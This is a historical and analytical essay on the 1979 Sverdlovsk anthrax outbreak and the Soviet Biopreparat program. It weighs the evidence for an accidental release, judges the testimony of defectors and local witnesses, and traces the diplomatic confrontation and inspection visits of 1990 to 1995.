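At this point the analyst puts the probability of a release at 60 percent. The remaining fact is the length of the outbreak. How much it should change the estimate depends on the incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms. Medical textbooks of the time gave a range of only a few days for inhalation anthrax. A leaflet printed in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 gave a usual period of 2 to 3 days for anthrax in general and a maximum of 8. The example uses a range of 2 to 6 days.

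The first patients entered hospital on 4 April. If symptoms take two to six days to appear, a single cloud must have passed by 2 April, and everyone it infected should have been ill by 8 April. But according to the Soviet physicians' daily counts, only 29 of the 96 patients had reached hospital by then. Another 47 arrived between 9 and 19 April, and 20 more after that, the last on 19 May. Slow journeys to hospital cannot explain the late arrivals, because the physicians said that fatal cases died within 48 hours of falling ill. Even if symptoms can take eight days to appear, 51 patients fell ill too late to have been infected by that cloud.

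On these assumptions a single release could not have caused the whole outbreak. A release would fit the evidence only if there was also a second leak or a later wave of infected meat, or if the Soviet figures were false, and the analyst might give such possibilities a combined chance of 4 percent. Infected meat easily explains a long outbreak, because people keep meat in refrigerators and traders go on selling it, so the analyst puts the chance of an outbreak this long at 80 percent if meat was the cause. The ratio of 4 to 80 percent is 1/20, so the odds of a release fall from 1.5 to 0.075, and its probability falls from 60 percent to 7 percent.

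If inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, as Meselson and colleagues later concluded, a single cloud could produce both the early and late cases. The probability of a long outbreak after a release then rises to perhaps 72 percent. The ratio becomes 0.9, so the length of the outbreak, which had seemed almost decisive, hardly changes the odds. They are now 1.35 to 1, which puts the probability of a release at 57 percent.

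The longer incubation period makes the final odds 18 times higher, whatever odds the analyst had before considering the length of the outbreak. The table's own result is less reliable, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the facts are independent. A cluster at a factory would by itself produce many adult victims and few families with two cases, so the table partly counts the same fact twice.

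An analyst in 1980 could not have known that the textbooks were wrong, but could have allowed for the possibility, since doctors had seen so few human cases of inhalation anthrax. Assigning even a 20 percent chance that the incubation period was weeks long raises the final probability of a release from 7 percent to about 25 percent, which would still have been high enough to justify a serious investigation of the airborne explanation.

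The Soviet figures also gave a reason to reconsider whether a single cloud had caused the outbreak. In 1980 Meselson had been puzzled by reports of a roughly steady flow of new cases for a month or more, which made a single cloud seem very unlikely. In the daily counts he published in 1988, there was no steady flow. Admissions peaked at ten on 10 April, and 74 of the 96 patients had arrived by 15 April. The fall in cases did not rule out the Soviet explanation, however, because officials were seizing uninspected meat by about that time.

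## Judging the testimony of defectors and local witnesses

By 1989 the dispute over Sverdlovsk had stalled because both sides were reasoning from the same incomplete facts. New evidence came from two senior Biopreparat scientists who left the country and from Sverdlovsk doctors who could now talk to reporters. Some of these witnesses accurately described what they had seen but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

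### What Pasechnik knew

Vladimir Pasechnik ran the Institute of Highly Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad. *Vladimir Pasechnik*, a Guardian obituary (Wright, 2001), reports that he had an unlimited budget and permission to recruit 400 of the best scientists, and that he expected to do basic research. In his first interview, with Urban (1993) in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, he said that nobody ever told him directly what the institute was for. He learned its purpose from top-secret documents that Moscow sent him.

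Pasechnik told Urban that he left out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to help stop it. He began planning his escape in 1988, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad, according to The New York Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (2001). In the summer of 1989 he volunteered to complete a deal with a French maker of laboratory equipment, and his superiors let him go to Toulouse as a reward for past work. He then telephoned the British embassy in Paris. Zilinskas reports that British intelligence verified his identity within hours and flew him to England.

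The published accounts of his life and defection differ on a surprising number of details, though none that affect what he said about Biopreparat. Urban says he defected on a business trip to Britain, and Wright says he defected at a scientific conference. The accounts also disagree about where he was born and how his father died. Reporters may have made mistakes, or British officials may have deliberately obscured his route.

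He knew some parts of the program much better than others. He had directed the work in Leningrad, where his institute had an explosive chamber and rooms for testing aerosols (clouds of fine airborne particles). He also knew what Biopreparat's council had ordered, including intensive work on plague from 1985. He knew less directly about the institutes at Obolensk and Koltsovo. He inferred from how the Soviet system worked that many high officials must have understood Biopreparat's purpose.

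### Why his account changed the estimate

Christopher Davis, a medical specialist on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, helped debrief Pasechnik. In an interview for American public television, Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he said that by the mid-to-late 1980s British analysts firmly believed a secret Soviet program existed. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but had few details about the weapons.

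Davis recalled that his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik's information, because it described a strategic program. Strategic weapons are designed to change the outcome of a whole war by striking an enemy's population at home. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, Pasechnik revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, though it's unclear whether this refers to staff, sites or output.

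Davis had some motive to present his service as well informed. The Pentagon's 1986 booklet did not mention Biopreparat, which suggests that at least the Americans lacked several basic facts about the program.

Pasechnik supplied information that satellites could not have. His institute was in the middle of Leningrad, so it used harmless vaccine strains of the microbes it studied. A photograph would have shown an ordinary research institute, and even a sample from its drains would probably have contained only microbes that a vaccine laboratory might keep. Whether work violates the treaty depends on its purpose, and Pasechnik had read the documents that stated the purpose. He also knew that institutes in three regions belonged to one organisation and worked for one customer. Analysts could go back to him with new questions for months.

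British officials were cautious about the defector at first because, according to Wright, people in the West knew little about him. A defector may exaggerate to make himself valuable, or a hostile service may have sent him to mislead. Davis describes debriefing him for months with colleagues from other fields, and says the Americans joined very early. By the following spring both governments were confident enough to accuse Moscow in private.

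British and American experts were able to check some of Pasechnik's claims when they visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. At Obolensk they found a steel chamber for explosive tests, similar in purpose to the one Pasechnik had described in Leningrad. They knew what they were looking for, so they might have read too much into ambiguous equipment. Better confirmation came in 1992 from the Russian government, which had no reason to confess falsely. Its foreign ministry declared to the United Nations that offensive research had taken place in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo.

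Even then, the managers in Leningrad kept denying it. Urban visited in December 1992 and interviewed Yevgeny Sventitsky, Pasechnik's successor, who said that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. He maintained this even after Urban told him that officials in Moscow had already confirmed its role. Another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director. Pasechnik said that Sventitsky had once been in charge of the explosive chamber, which would explain his reluctance.

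Pasechnik's account of the plague work is harder to assess. He told Urban that experiments to make plague resistant to antibiotics had not succeeded by the time he left. Eight years after that interview, Wright wrote that by 1987 the Soviets could make enough "super plagues" each week to kill 500,000 people. Davis thought it very difficult to tell how far the work had got. Pasechnik's account is the most modest, and it is probably the one to trust because he was closest to the work.

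### What Alibek could and could not know

Kanatjan Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, was Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 to 1992, according to Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*. He therefore knew much more about the whole network than Pasechnik, who had run one institute. For years he had believed the KGB's claim that the Americans were cheating. Alibek and Handelman write that a tour of former American weapons sites in December 1991 convinced him that the American program had ended. He resigned in 1992, fled to the United States with his family, and went through many debriefings.

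Wright says that Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's evidence. But the two men had worked for the same organisation, so where both were repeating what they had heard at headquarters, their agreement is worth little more than one source. Wampler and Blanton summarise an unsigned memorandum of September 1992 whose author had spent years collecting information from former Soviet citizens involved in the program. These informants also described a transfer of weapons research to civilian institutes in the 1970s. This looks like independent support, but Wampler and Blanton do not name the informants, who may include the two defectors.

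The table sorts some of the defectors' claims by how they knew and what anyone could check.

| Claim | How he knew | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik: the Leningrad institute did weapons research | He ran it and read its orders | Russia's declaration of 1992 |
| Pasechnik: the institutes formed one secret network | Orders from headquarters and dealings with other institutes | The 1991 visits, Alibek and the declaration |
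| Pasechnik: a plague attack would kill half the people in a city of 100,000 | An estimate | None |
| Alibek: the Stepnogorsk plant was built to mass-produce anthrax | Senior work in Biopreparat, including on the strain made there | An American visit in 1995 |
| Alibek: Sverdlovsk had held hundreds of tons of biological weapons | Probably army colleagues | None |
| Alibek: a missing filter caused the 1979 leak | Other people told him | Similar stories, but no published document |

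Alibek was most reliable about Biopreparat itself. Kazakhstan became independent in 1991, and an American team was able to visit Stepnogorsk in 1995. According to Wampler and Blanton, the plant could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Visitors could judge a claim about capacity by looking at the buildings and equipment.

They could not do the same for the stockpile in Sverdlovsk. Alibek told Frontline that the base there, Compound 19, had "hundreds of tons" of weapons, but it belonged to the defence ministry and he had never worked there. General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defence ministry claimed in 1998 that the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. This is very hard to believe, because the institute's main task was bulk production, but showing that his claim is false would not prove Alibek's figure.

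Specialists also disagree about how much anthrax escaped. Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, which supported the view of American analysts that pounds of spores must have escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at this figure. Alibek's testimony could not settle the question, because even a factory producing anthrax on that scale could have a very small leak.

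### Jobs, publicity and memory

Both defectors later earned a living from their expertise. Pasechnik worked for ten years at a British government research centre at Porton Down and then founded a drug company. Alibek was a program manager at the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research contractor, when he testified to Congress in May 1998, and his memoir came out the following year.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that either man invented anything for money. But a man whose employers value him for his knowledge of a threat has little reason to say the threat is smaller than people think. A memoir also needs a clear story, and other writers who repeat it can easily turn "someone told me" into "this is what happened". The story of the missing filter changed in roughly this way.

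A defector's early, private statements are less subject to these pressures. Pasechnik spoke to his debriefers in 1989 and 1990 without a public audience, and the press did not name him until Urban's interview appeared in January 1993 (Zilinskas puts it in 1994). Historians would need the original debriefing records to tell whether his or Alibek's claims grew over time, but as far as is publicly known, those records are still secret.

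The witnesses may also have come to describe their own conduct more favorably over time. Pasechnik told Urban that he learned only after defecting that his work broke a treaty. Other Biopreparat scientists have made similar claims, which nobody can check. His descriptions of laboratories deserve more trust, since other people later visited some of the sites.

### The doctors who stayed

Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost relaxed censorship in the late 1980s, letting Soviet reporters publish stories that would once have gotten them fired. In August 1990 the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* printed *Military Secret* (Zenova, 1990), an investigation by its Urals correspondent, Natalya Zenova. She had interviewed doctors who treated the victims, and she argued that a deadly cloud had drifted from the military base over the city.

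The doctors' observations were good. N. Bezrukov, an anaesthetist at Hospital No. 20, remembered patients arriving one after another with what looked like pneumonia but progressed far too fast. He said the hospital recorded the first six deaths as bacterial pneumonia and the last six as anthrax. He also corrected a popular rumour about lead coffins, saying the coffins were coated with tar. Another doctor, whom Zenova identified only as N. A., had worked with colleagues to compare the patients' locations on a map with a diagram of local winds. The patients all came from the same area, and everyone knew what was there. Meselson and colleagues later used a much more careful version of the same method to reach their conclusion.

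The explanations were much worse. Bezrukov and his colleagues had stayed at the hospital, expecting to fall ill, but nobody did. He reasoned that the staff would have caught the disease if it had travelled through the air, and the victims' families would have caught it if it had come from food. He concluded that genetic engineers had made bacteria that targeted people of fighting age. N. A. suspected a mixture of anthrax and plague.

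The staff had stayed healthy because anthrax rarely spreads between people. Scientists later reconstructed the bacteria's genome from victims' preserved tissue. Debunking Denialism (2018), a science blog, reports that they placed it among other Asian strains and found no evidence of genetic engineering.

Bezrukov's medical training made him a reliable observer of patients but gave him no knowledge of secret laboratories. A sceptic reading Zenova in 1990 could easily have dismissed him altogether because of his theory about targeted bacteria, and so lost valuable testimony about the symptoms, the speed of the deaths and the absence of infections among staff.

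Zenova's work with documents was better evidence than the doctors' theories. She found in the city's registry archives that the first patients at Hospital No. 20 had died on 9 April, but the local papers did not warn about infected livestock until 13 April. This suggested to her that officials had fitted the animal story to human deaths that had already happened. It was a reasonable clue, though the later warning does not prove that the animals fell ill after the people did.

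She also added up the deaths: 12 at Hospital No. 20, 42 autopsies at Hospital No. 40 and several cases elsewhere. Her total of about 70 was close to the documented 66. An official medical article had called the human cases "isolated", and she asked how that could be true when the city had prepared about 500 hospital beds.

Zenova's article also supports Alexander Pashkov's memory of an American reporter phoning the newsroom of *Evening Sverdlovsk* in 1979. Zenova had worked there too. In her version, the staff stared at the telephone in horror until one of them answered, put on an uneducated accent and said nobody was in. She admitted that none of the local journalists had tried to investigate at the time.

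### What glasnost could not open

American intelligence agencies noticed the article within days. Wampler and Blanton list a Defense Intelligence Agency cable of 30 August and a CIA report of 4 September entitled *BW Accident Exposed*. That title was too strong, because Zenova called her conclusion a private opinion and asked parliament to investigate. The CIA thought that Boris Yeltsin's long association with Sverdlovsk might force a new official explanation, but that the recent cleaning of the military site might prevent a thorough inquiry.

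Witnesses still took a risk by talking. One of Zenova's doctors used only initials, and officials had told that doctor very politely in 1979 that it would be better to keep quiet. Strangers had tried to take a death certificate from a victim's family, who refused to hand it over. According to a later Russian official note, the state destroyed records of the outbreak under a decision of 4 December 1990, after the press had started asking for evidence.

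A freer press also published suspicions that nobody could confirm. In May 1992, Urinbay Yesirkepov, a doctor and local deputy in Muynak, near the Aral Sea, wrote about the army's test island in an article translated in JPRS's *Science & Technology* (1992). He gave useful details about a real weapons site, reporting that the authorities had banned fishing around the island since 1950 and that guards had locked up the crews of civilian ships that approached it. But he also suggested, without showing any connection, that the army's work might explain dead antelopes, cancer and birth defects across the district. Airborne salt and dust from the drying sea were other possible causes.

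Foreign reporters could now go to Sverdlovsk as well. Peter Gumbel, the Moscow correspondent of the *Wall Street Journal*, went there twice in 1991 and discussed his findings by telephone with Matthew Meselson. Gumbel had located victims' homes near the base and found 43 graves he believed were theirs. Two local physicians told him they had unpublished data, apparently from autopsies, that contradicted the official account, but they would not let him see it. The physicians may have been Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, the pathologists who had kept tissue from the victims.

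Gumbel also tried to trace the contaminated animal feed. Local people at Aramil told him that no factory there made it, which seemed to expose a Soviet lie. Meselson then checked his own notes and found Aramil connected with the feed, but no record that anyone produced it there. In his notes of their August conversation, he admitted that he had assumed it was made there when he wrote his 1988 article. The false detail may have been Meselson's mistake rather than the witnesses'.

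Meselson still believed that food had caused the outbreak. According to his notes of their July conversation, he told Gumbel that his overall conclusion was "ingestion and skin contact, not by inhalation". This went further than his public position that the Soviet story was plausible but unproven. He relied on the length of the outbreak, the near absence of children among the victims and the photographs Vladimir Nikiforov had shown. He also thought that many hours of informal conversation with the Soviet physicians strongly indicated that they were honest.

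That last reason was weak, because honest people can repeat a false story. Gumbel took a more promising approach by visiting places and questioning people who had no part in the official account, but he got no definite answer either. Vets confirmed that animals had caught anthrax around the time of the outbreak, but could not remember whether this was before or after the first human cases.

By then British and American officials had known Pasechnik's story for more than a year. They kept it secret to protect him and their negotiations, so nobody could use it to correct the public debate. Even if they had released it, it would not have proved what happened at Compound 19, because he had worked for the other half of the program.

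### How often an insider defects

The Soviet case allows a rough estimate of how often a secret program loses a senior insider to a foreign government. This leak rate is the number of defectors divided by the number of person-years, where a person-year is one person working for one year.

About 15 years passed between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. With 30,000 staff, that is one defector in 450,000 person-years, or about 2 per million. The rate is much higher if the calculation counts only people who knew something worth telling. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens, so the second row uses 1,500. The last row uses the earlier rough guess of 200 people whom the state had officially told that the work was offensive.

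| Group | People | Person-years over 15 years | Defectors per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 30,000 | 450,000 | 2.2 |
| Pathogen specialists | 1,500 | 22,500 | 44 |
| Staff cleared to know the purpose | 200 | 3,000 | 333 |

All three rates are calculated with a constant number of staff, but the number changed over time. For example, Pasechnik's institute began serious work only in 1980. If Biopreparat had on average half as many people as the table uses, the rates double. The estimate of pathogen specialists also comes from a wider count of more than 40,000 workers, which may include military laboratories.

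The calculation includes only one defector because he is the only senior one from those years whose name and defection date are public. The Federation of American Scientists mentions others whose identities remain secret. Adding Alibek and extending the period to 18 years gives rates of 3.7 per million for all staff and 74 per million for the specialists, but Alibek left after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when getting out was easier.

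One defection is also very weak evidence for a rate. By the usual statistical method, it is compatible with an underlying average of anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 defections over the period, or about 1 to 250 per million person-years for the specialists. Ending the period with Pasechnik's defection also pushes the estimate up, because it guarantees that the period contains at least one.

Suppose, though, that the rate of 44 defections per million person-years is exact and that people decide to defect independently. The chance that nobody defects is then e^(−*rnt*), where *r* is the rate per person-year, *n* the number of specialists and *t* the number of years. For 1,500 specialists over 15 years, the exponent is about −1, so the chance is about 37 percent. Biopreparat could easily have reached 1989 without losing a senior scientist, and British and American officials would have had to keep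 relying on the incomplete evidence they already had.

The Soviet defection rate is a poor guide to other countries because it depended on scientists' opportunities to leave as well as their wish to. Pasechnik wanted to defect in 1988 but had to wait for a trip abroad. He told Urban that many of his colleagues were cynical and saw no reason to give up a well-paid job. A defector also needs a foreign government that will take him in and believe him. If Moscow had never let Pasechnik go to Toulouse, there might have been no defectors before 1990, even with just as many unhappy scientists in the program.

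## Confronting the government and inspecting the sites

Britain and the United States knew from Pasechnik's evidence where to look, but they had no right to enter a Soviet laboratory and had to ask the government that was hiding the program to let them in. Historians can follow that government's reaction closely because Vitaly Kataev, the Central Committee official whose papers also record the Politburo's 1986 plans, kept officials' memos to one another. Hoffman published eight of these documents, dating from December 1989 to August 1990.

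### What Soviet officials told each other

After Pasechnik defected, Soviet officials expected hard questions. An internal note of 19 December 1989 recorded that people at home and abroad kept asking about Sverdlovsk, and that a high-level discussion had ended with a decision to keep saying the outbreak had natural causes. The note also hinted that the military base might have been involved, so at least some of those who kept the cover story had reason to doubt it.

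The foreign ministry tried to soften this position a little. On 5 January 1990 it sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution, which proposed exchanging some information with the United States and telling the West that the accident was under investigation. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, objected strongly. He wrote that there had been no accident at the base, and that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons.

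Yazov's second argument was that Moscow had repeatedly denied having the weapons, so any new openness would expose those denials as lies. This argument would have applied whatever had happened in Sverdlovsk.

The foreign ministry gave in the next day. Viktor Karpov, a deputy minister, called the passage "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and it was removed from the draft. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Kataev, complained that Karpov had had no right to disclose information about biological weapons, although he had only circulated a draft resolution. The attempt at openness failed after six days, four months before any Western government formally protested.

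### The protest of May 1990

On 14 May 1990 (15 May in some accounts), the British and American ambassadors, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, was one of the officials who received it. According to his notes, the ambassadors said they had information that the Soviet Union had a large-scale, secret biological weapons program.

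Gorbachev asked for an explanation from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry. In a letter dated 15 May, Zaikov gave what Hoffman calls "a very selective spin" on the program's history. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to the world, to each other, and even to their president.

How much Gorbachev already knew is uncertain. The University of Maryland slides list him among the four people who knew everything in about 1990, while Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before the letter is unclear. A leader who knew everything would hardly have needed Zaikov's account, unless he wanted a written version to repeat to foreigners. But after 15 May he could not claim that nobody had told him about the program.

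Two days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised the matter with his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. They were driving, with only two interpreters in the car, to see a monastery at Zagorsk, which was also the site of one of the defence ministry's biological institutes. Baker handed over a short paper on what the Americans knew. By Baker's account, Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". The documents show that Shevardnadze had taken part in discussions of the concealment.

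Bush spoke to Gorbachev privately at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. Officials met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to draft the reply. Shevardnadze's talking points for his meeting with Baker, dated 1 August, included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

This claim was carefully limited. The extended deadline for destroying the stockpiles ran into 1990, so the claim may have been close to literally true by that August, but it left out the research, which had never stopped. Shevardnadze later hinted in his memoirs that he had deceived Baker, and added that "lying is always unproductive".

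### Why the two governments kept quiet

Bush had already avoided the subject at the Malta summit in December 1989, when he and Gorbachev had to discuss the future of Germany and Gorbachev was losing power at home. Their governments were also negotiating treaties on long-range nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. If Washington had publicly accused Moscow of cheating on one treaty, the Senate would probably have been less willing to approve others. A scandal might also have helped Gorbachev's hard-line opponents.

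Some of these motives are inferences from the timing of diplomatic events. But David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visits that followed, also thought the political situation limited how hard the two governments could push. He adds in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) that an investigation would have been inconceivable in earlier years.

Raising the matter privately helped the two governments get access. Gorbachev could invite foreign experts to Biopreparat sites without admitting anything to his own public, and he did so before the end of 1990. A public accusation might have produced the same flat denials as in 1980.

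The disadvantage was that Soviet officials could lie to Baker with few consequences, since no parliament, newspaper or scientific body knew what he had asked. They also gained time, as eight months passed between the protest and the first visit.

On 6 February 1991, a few weeks after the visits, Bush sent Congress a report, *Soviet Non-compliance with Arms Control Agreements*. It stated that the Soviet Union had maintained an active offensive program since the 1930s and was still violating the treaty. But the evidence from Pasechnik and the inspectors stayed secret.

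### Four institutes in January 1991

The visits took months to arrange. Negotiators had to agree on the length of each visit, the size of the team, which vaccinations its members needed, what they could record and where the boundaries of each site lay. They also agreed in advance which institutes the team would see. According to Kelly, this gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare a cover story for each site.

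The British and Americans chose four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well: Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo and his own in Leningrad. Their joint team had no more than 15 members, including interpreters and support staff. Few had any experience of arms control inspections, and hardly any had inspected a biological weapons site.

The main disputes, as Kelly describes them, were these:

| Institute | What the inspectors wanted to examine | What their hosts did |
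|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | Aerosol test chambers and plague laboratories | Refused entry, citing quarantine rules |
| Obolensk | A chamber for explosive tests | Resisted a close examination |
| Koltsovo | Research on smallpox | Contradicted technical staff who had admitted to it |
| Leningrad | Aerosol and explosive test chambers | Said they were for agricultural projects |
| Leningrad | Enclosed milling machines | Said they were for grinding salt |

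The smallpox admission was particularly serious because the disease no longer existed in nature, and under international arrangements only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, were supposed to keep the virus. Senior officials at Koltsovo, in Siberia, could not properly explain why their institute had it.

Even so, the team left without what Kelly calls the "smoking gun". A defensive program might also study plague, or test how well masks and detectors work against an aerosol. The inspectors had little time at each site and could not examine documents that might have shown what the work was for. The two sides also argued over whether the inspectors could take samples.

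The poor explanations made the inspectors more suspicious. A quarantine rule might be a good reason to keep visitors out of one laboratory, but it was less believable when the closed rooms were the ones that mattered most to the investigation and Pasechnik had already described the work. Without his evidence, the inspectors might have accepted some of the answers or not known which rooms to ask for.

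Kelly wrote in 2002 that the officials at Obolensk knew a closer look at the explosive chamber would reveal damning evidence. He could be more certain of this than the inspectors had been in 1991, because Alibek, who accompanied them on the Soviet side, later confirmed that his colleagues had deceived them.

Gorbachev had not at first asked for anything in return, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected to visit American sites too. In December 1991 a Soviet delegation visited a contractor that made vaccines for the army and three military sites that had once been part of the American weapons program. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas they saw decaying storage bunkers and derelict lines for filling weapons. The Soviet side claimed that the United States had kept a mothballed capability, but the tour convinced Alibek that it had not. The claim gave Soviet officials a useful answer to questions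 about their own active program.

### What Yeltsin admitted

The Soviet Union dissolved that month. Boris Yeltsin, now the leader of an independent Russia, had much less reason than Gorbachev to defend Soviet secrets. In January 1992, shortly before a trip to the United States, he conceded "a lag in implementing" the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wampler and Blanton, he told Bush in February that the American accusations were right and that a military accident had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. On 4 April he promised pensions to the victims' families, and a week later he issued his decree on complying with the treaty.

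Yeltsin's best-known public admission appeared in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* on 27 May 1992. On 16 June the Los Angeles Times carried a Washington Post report, *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79*, that quoted the interview at some length. Yeltsin said that the KGB had privately admitted that "our military development was the cause". The report is evidence against some later writers, who doubt that he made the admission and trace the story to a translator's footnote in the English edition of his autobiography.

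Wampler and Blanton print a longer translation of the same passage, with the interviewer's questions. Its wording differs in several places. For example, Andropov orders the defence minister to "liquidate" the facilities in the newspaper version, but orders them "scrapped" in the longer one. This suggests that two people translated the passage separately from Russian, which a footnote in a book would not explain.

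The exact date is less certain. Wampler and Blanton quote an interview from 27 May, in which Yeltsin recalled telling Bush, "We are still deceiving you", but they place the KGB passage in a later interview. If they are right, the later interview must have appeared by mid-June, when American readers saw the KGB passage. Either way, Yeltsin made the admission in the Russian press that spring or early summer.

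Yeltsin's statement was weaker evidence about the accident than it sounded, because he was repeating what the KGB had told him and the quoted words do not explain how people were infected. Before the report came out, the American arms control scholar John Steinbruner (1992) asked in a letter to Joshua Lederberg whether the KGB had specifically told Yeltsin that the anthrax spread through the air. If it had not, he thought, the account that the Soviet physicians gave in 1988 might have been "accurate but incomplete" rather than a direct misrepresentation. The scientists who went to Sverdlovsk that June still had to find out how the victims had caught the disease.

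Parts of Yeltsin's story are also doubtful. He said he had kept silent for years because nobody had asked him, but Mishustina had written to him about the leak in late 1991, and he had passed her letter to an adviser with a note that the case needed investigation. He also said that Andropov had ordered the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, to close the facilities. But Andropov, as head of the KGB, had no authority to give Ustinov orders, and according to Meselson's summary of Yeltsin's memoirs, Andropov never answered him. Yeltsin's claim that the laboratories had simply moved to another region does fit the transfer of production to Stepnogorsk.

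Yeltsin had run the region in 1979, so he had something to gain by blaming the army and the KGB. His statement was still strong evidence that the state had lied, because a president rarely admits that his country broke a treaty unless he believes it did.

### A president who may not have been in control

American officials soon doubted whether Yeltsin's decree had ended the program. They told reporters in 1992 that Russia had not met repeated requests for proof, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow*. They complained mainly that Russia had not properly explained how the Soviet Union had used Biopreparat as a cover. They suspected that military officers were hiding parts of the program from Yeltsin.

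In August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and Lawrence Eagleburger, who was running the State Department, put this suspicion in a private letter to the Russian foreign minister. Urban obtained a copy. They wrote that some of the offensive work was continuing "covertly and without his knowledge", and claimed that it included preparations to produce antibiotic-resistant plague on an industrial scale. Kelly reports that new information from defectors prompted their complaint. The claim about plague went further than Pasechnik's account, in which the plague experiments had not succeeded by 1989. No public evidence shows whether the claim was right.

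The Russian foreign ministry could not settle the question either. Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, told Urban that when his ministry questioned the people at Biopreparat, "they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

Berdennikov nevertheless made the clearest official admission. At a news conference on 14 September 1992, he said that the Soviet Union had violated the convention with an offensive program that ran "from 1946 until March of 1992" (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

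The starting date is odd, because the Soviet program began in the late 1920s. It probably came from the declaration form that the treaty's parties had agreed to in 1991, which covered only biological weapons work done after 1 January 1946. Russia could follow the form's instructions and still leave out nearly two decades of the program's history.

### The Trilateral Statement

The news conference followed two days of talks in Moscow between Russia, Britain and the United States. The talks produced a joint document, usually called the Trilateral Statement, whose text appears in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). In it, Russia confirmed it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its test site. It also said it had cut the staff of its military biological programs by half and their research funding by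 30 percent.

The three governments agreed on different terms for civilian and military sites. Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. After the first visits in Russia, Russian experts would visit comparable American and British sites. For military sites, the governments promised only to set up working groups to discuss reciprocal visits.

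Outsiders could therefore visit Biopreparat but had no agreed way into Compound 19 or the other defence ministry institutes. The joint text also left unclear when Russia could visit American sites. An American official quoted by the FAS said that opening American civilian sites depended on a "positive outcome" of the first visits in Russia, a condition that was not in the text.

The first test came in November 1992, when a commission of senior Russian academics investigated Pasechnik's old institute on Yeltsin's orders. British and American observers attended and, according to Kelly, asked the questions while the academics mostly watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, but the observers were frustrated by how superficial the inquiry was and by the work still going on there.

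### How the visits broke down

British and American officials visited four sites in two trips, from 5 to 16 October 1993 and from 10 to 21 January 1994. The British government gave parliament these dates but refused to name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality (Hansard, 1999). Kelly later identified them as Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk.

The visitors had to give only 24 hours' notice, though in practice they often gave it on a Friday for a Monday visit. Disputes over site boundaries caused more trouble. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also suspected. The Russians defined each site by its legal owner, so a building next door could count as a separate site. The Russians offered to open neighbouring sites only if the visitors gave up others on their list of four.

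Even with these limits, the teams found evidence at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk of biological activity since 1975 that did not fit civilian work. They found aerosol test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines, and large production areas in buildings strengthened against attack. Some laboratories had much stricter containment than their current work needed. Buildings like these are harder than equipment to explain away or to remove before visitors arrive. The teams could tell from them what the plants had been designed for, but not whether secret work continued elsewhere.

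In February and March 1994, Russian experts in turn visited a government animal disease laboratory, the British vaccine company Evans Medical and two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. One of the Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana, had been an American weapons plant in the Second World War and had long been derelict. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Evans Medical, with help from government advisers, answered the Russians' questions comfortably and showed that it had done nothing forbidden.

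The visits to Pfizer alarmed the American drug industry. Kelly thinks the industry's hostility contributed to Washington's decision in 2001 to reject a verification agreement for the whole treaty. If he is right, trying to inspect one country suspected of cheating made it harder to check whether any member was complying.

The three governments then tried to write rules for visiting military sites. They met in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that autumn, in September according to Hansard and in October according to Kelly. The draft rules would have limited each visit to two days, kept visitors out of parts of each site and required both sides to agree on the purpose beforehand. In London the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their past programs, but Russia gave none in return. Its presentation in Moscow fell far short of what the Americans and British expected.

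The visitors also no longer had the unrestricted access that Russia had originally promised. An agreement of May 1993 limited sampling and recording and introduced "managed access", which lets a host protect sensitive information by restricting what visitors can see. A company may need this to protect a secret recipe, but managed access works only if the host cooperates and offers another way to answer the visitors' questions. When the Russians restricted access without giving convincing answers, the visitors trusted them less.

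Russia never opened a military site to the inspectors. The two sides last met in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, but nobody replied. Russia had caused most of the obstruction, but by then Washington had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed. Kelly blames the final collapse on a lack of collective resolve.

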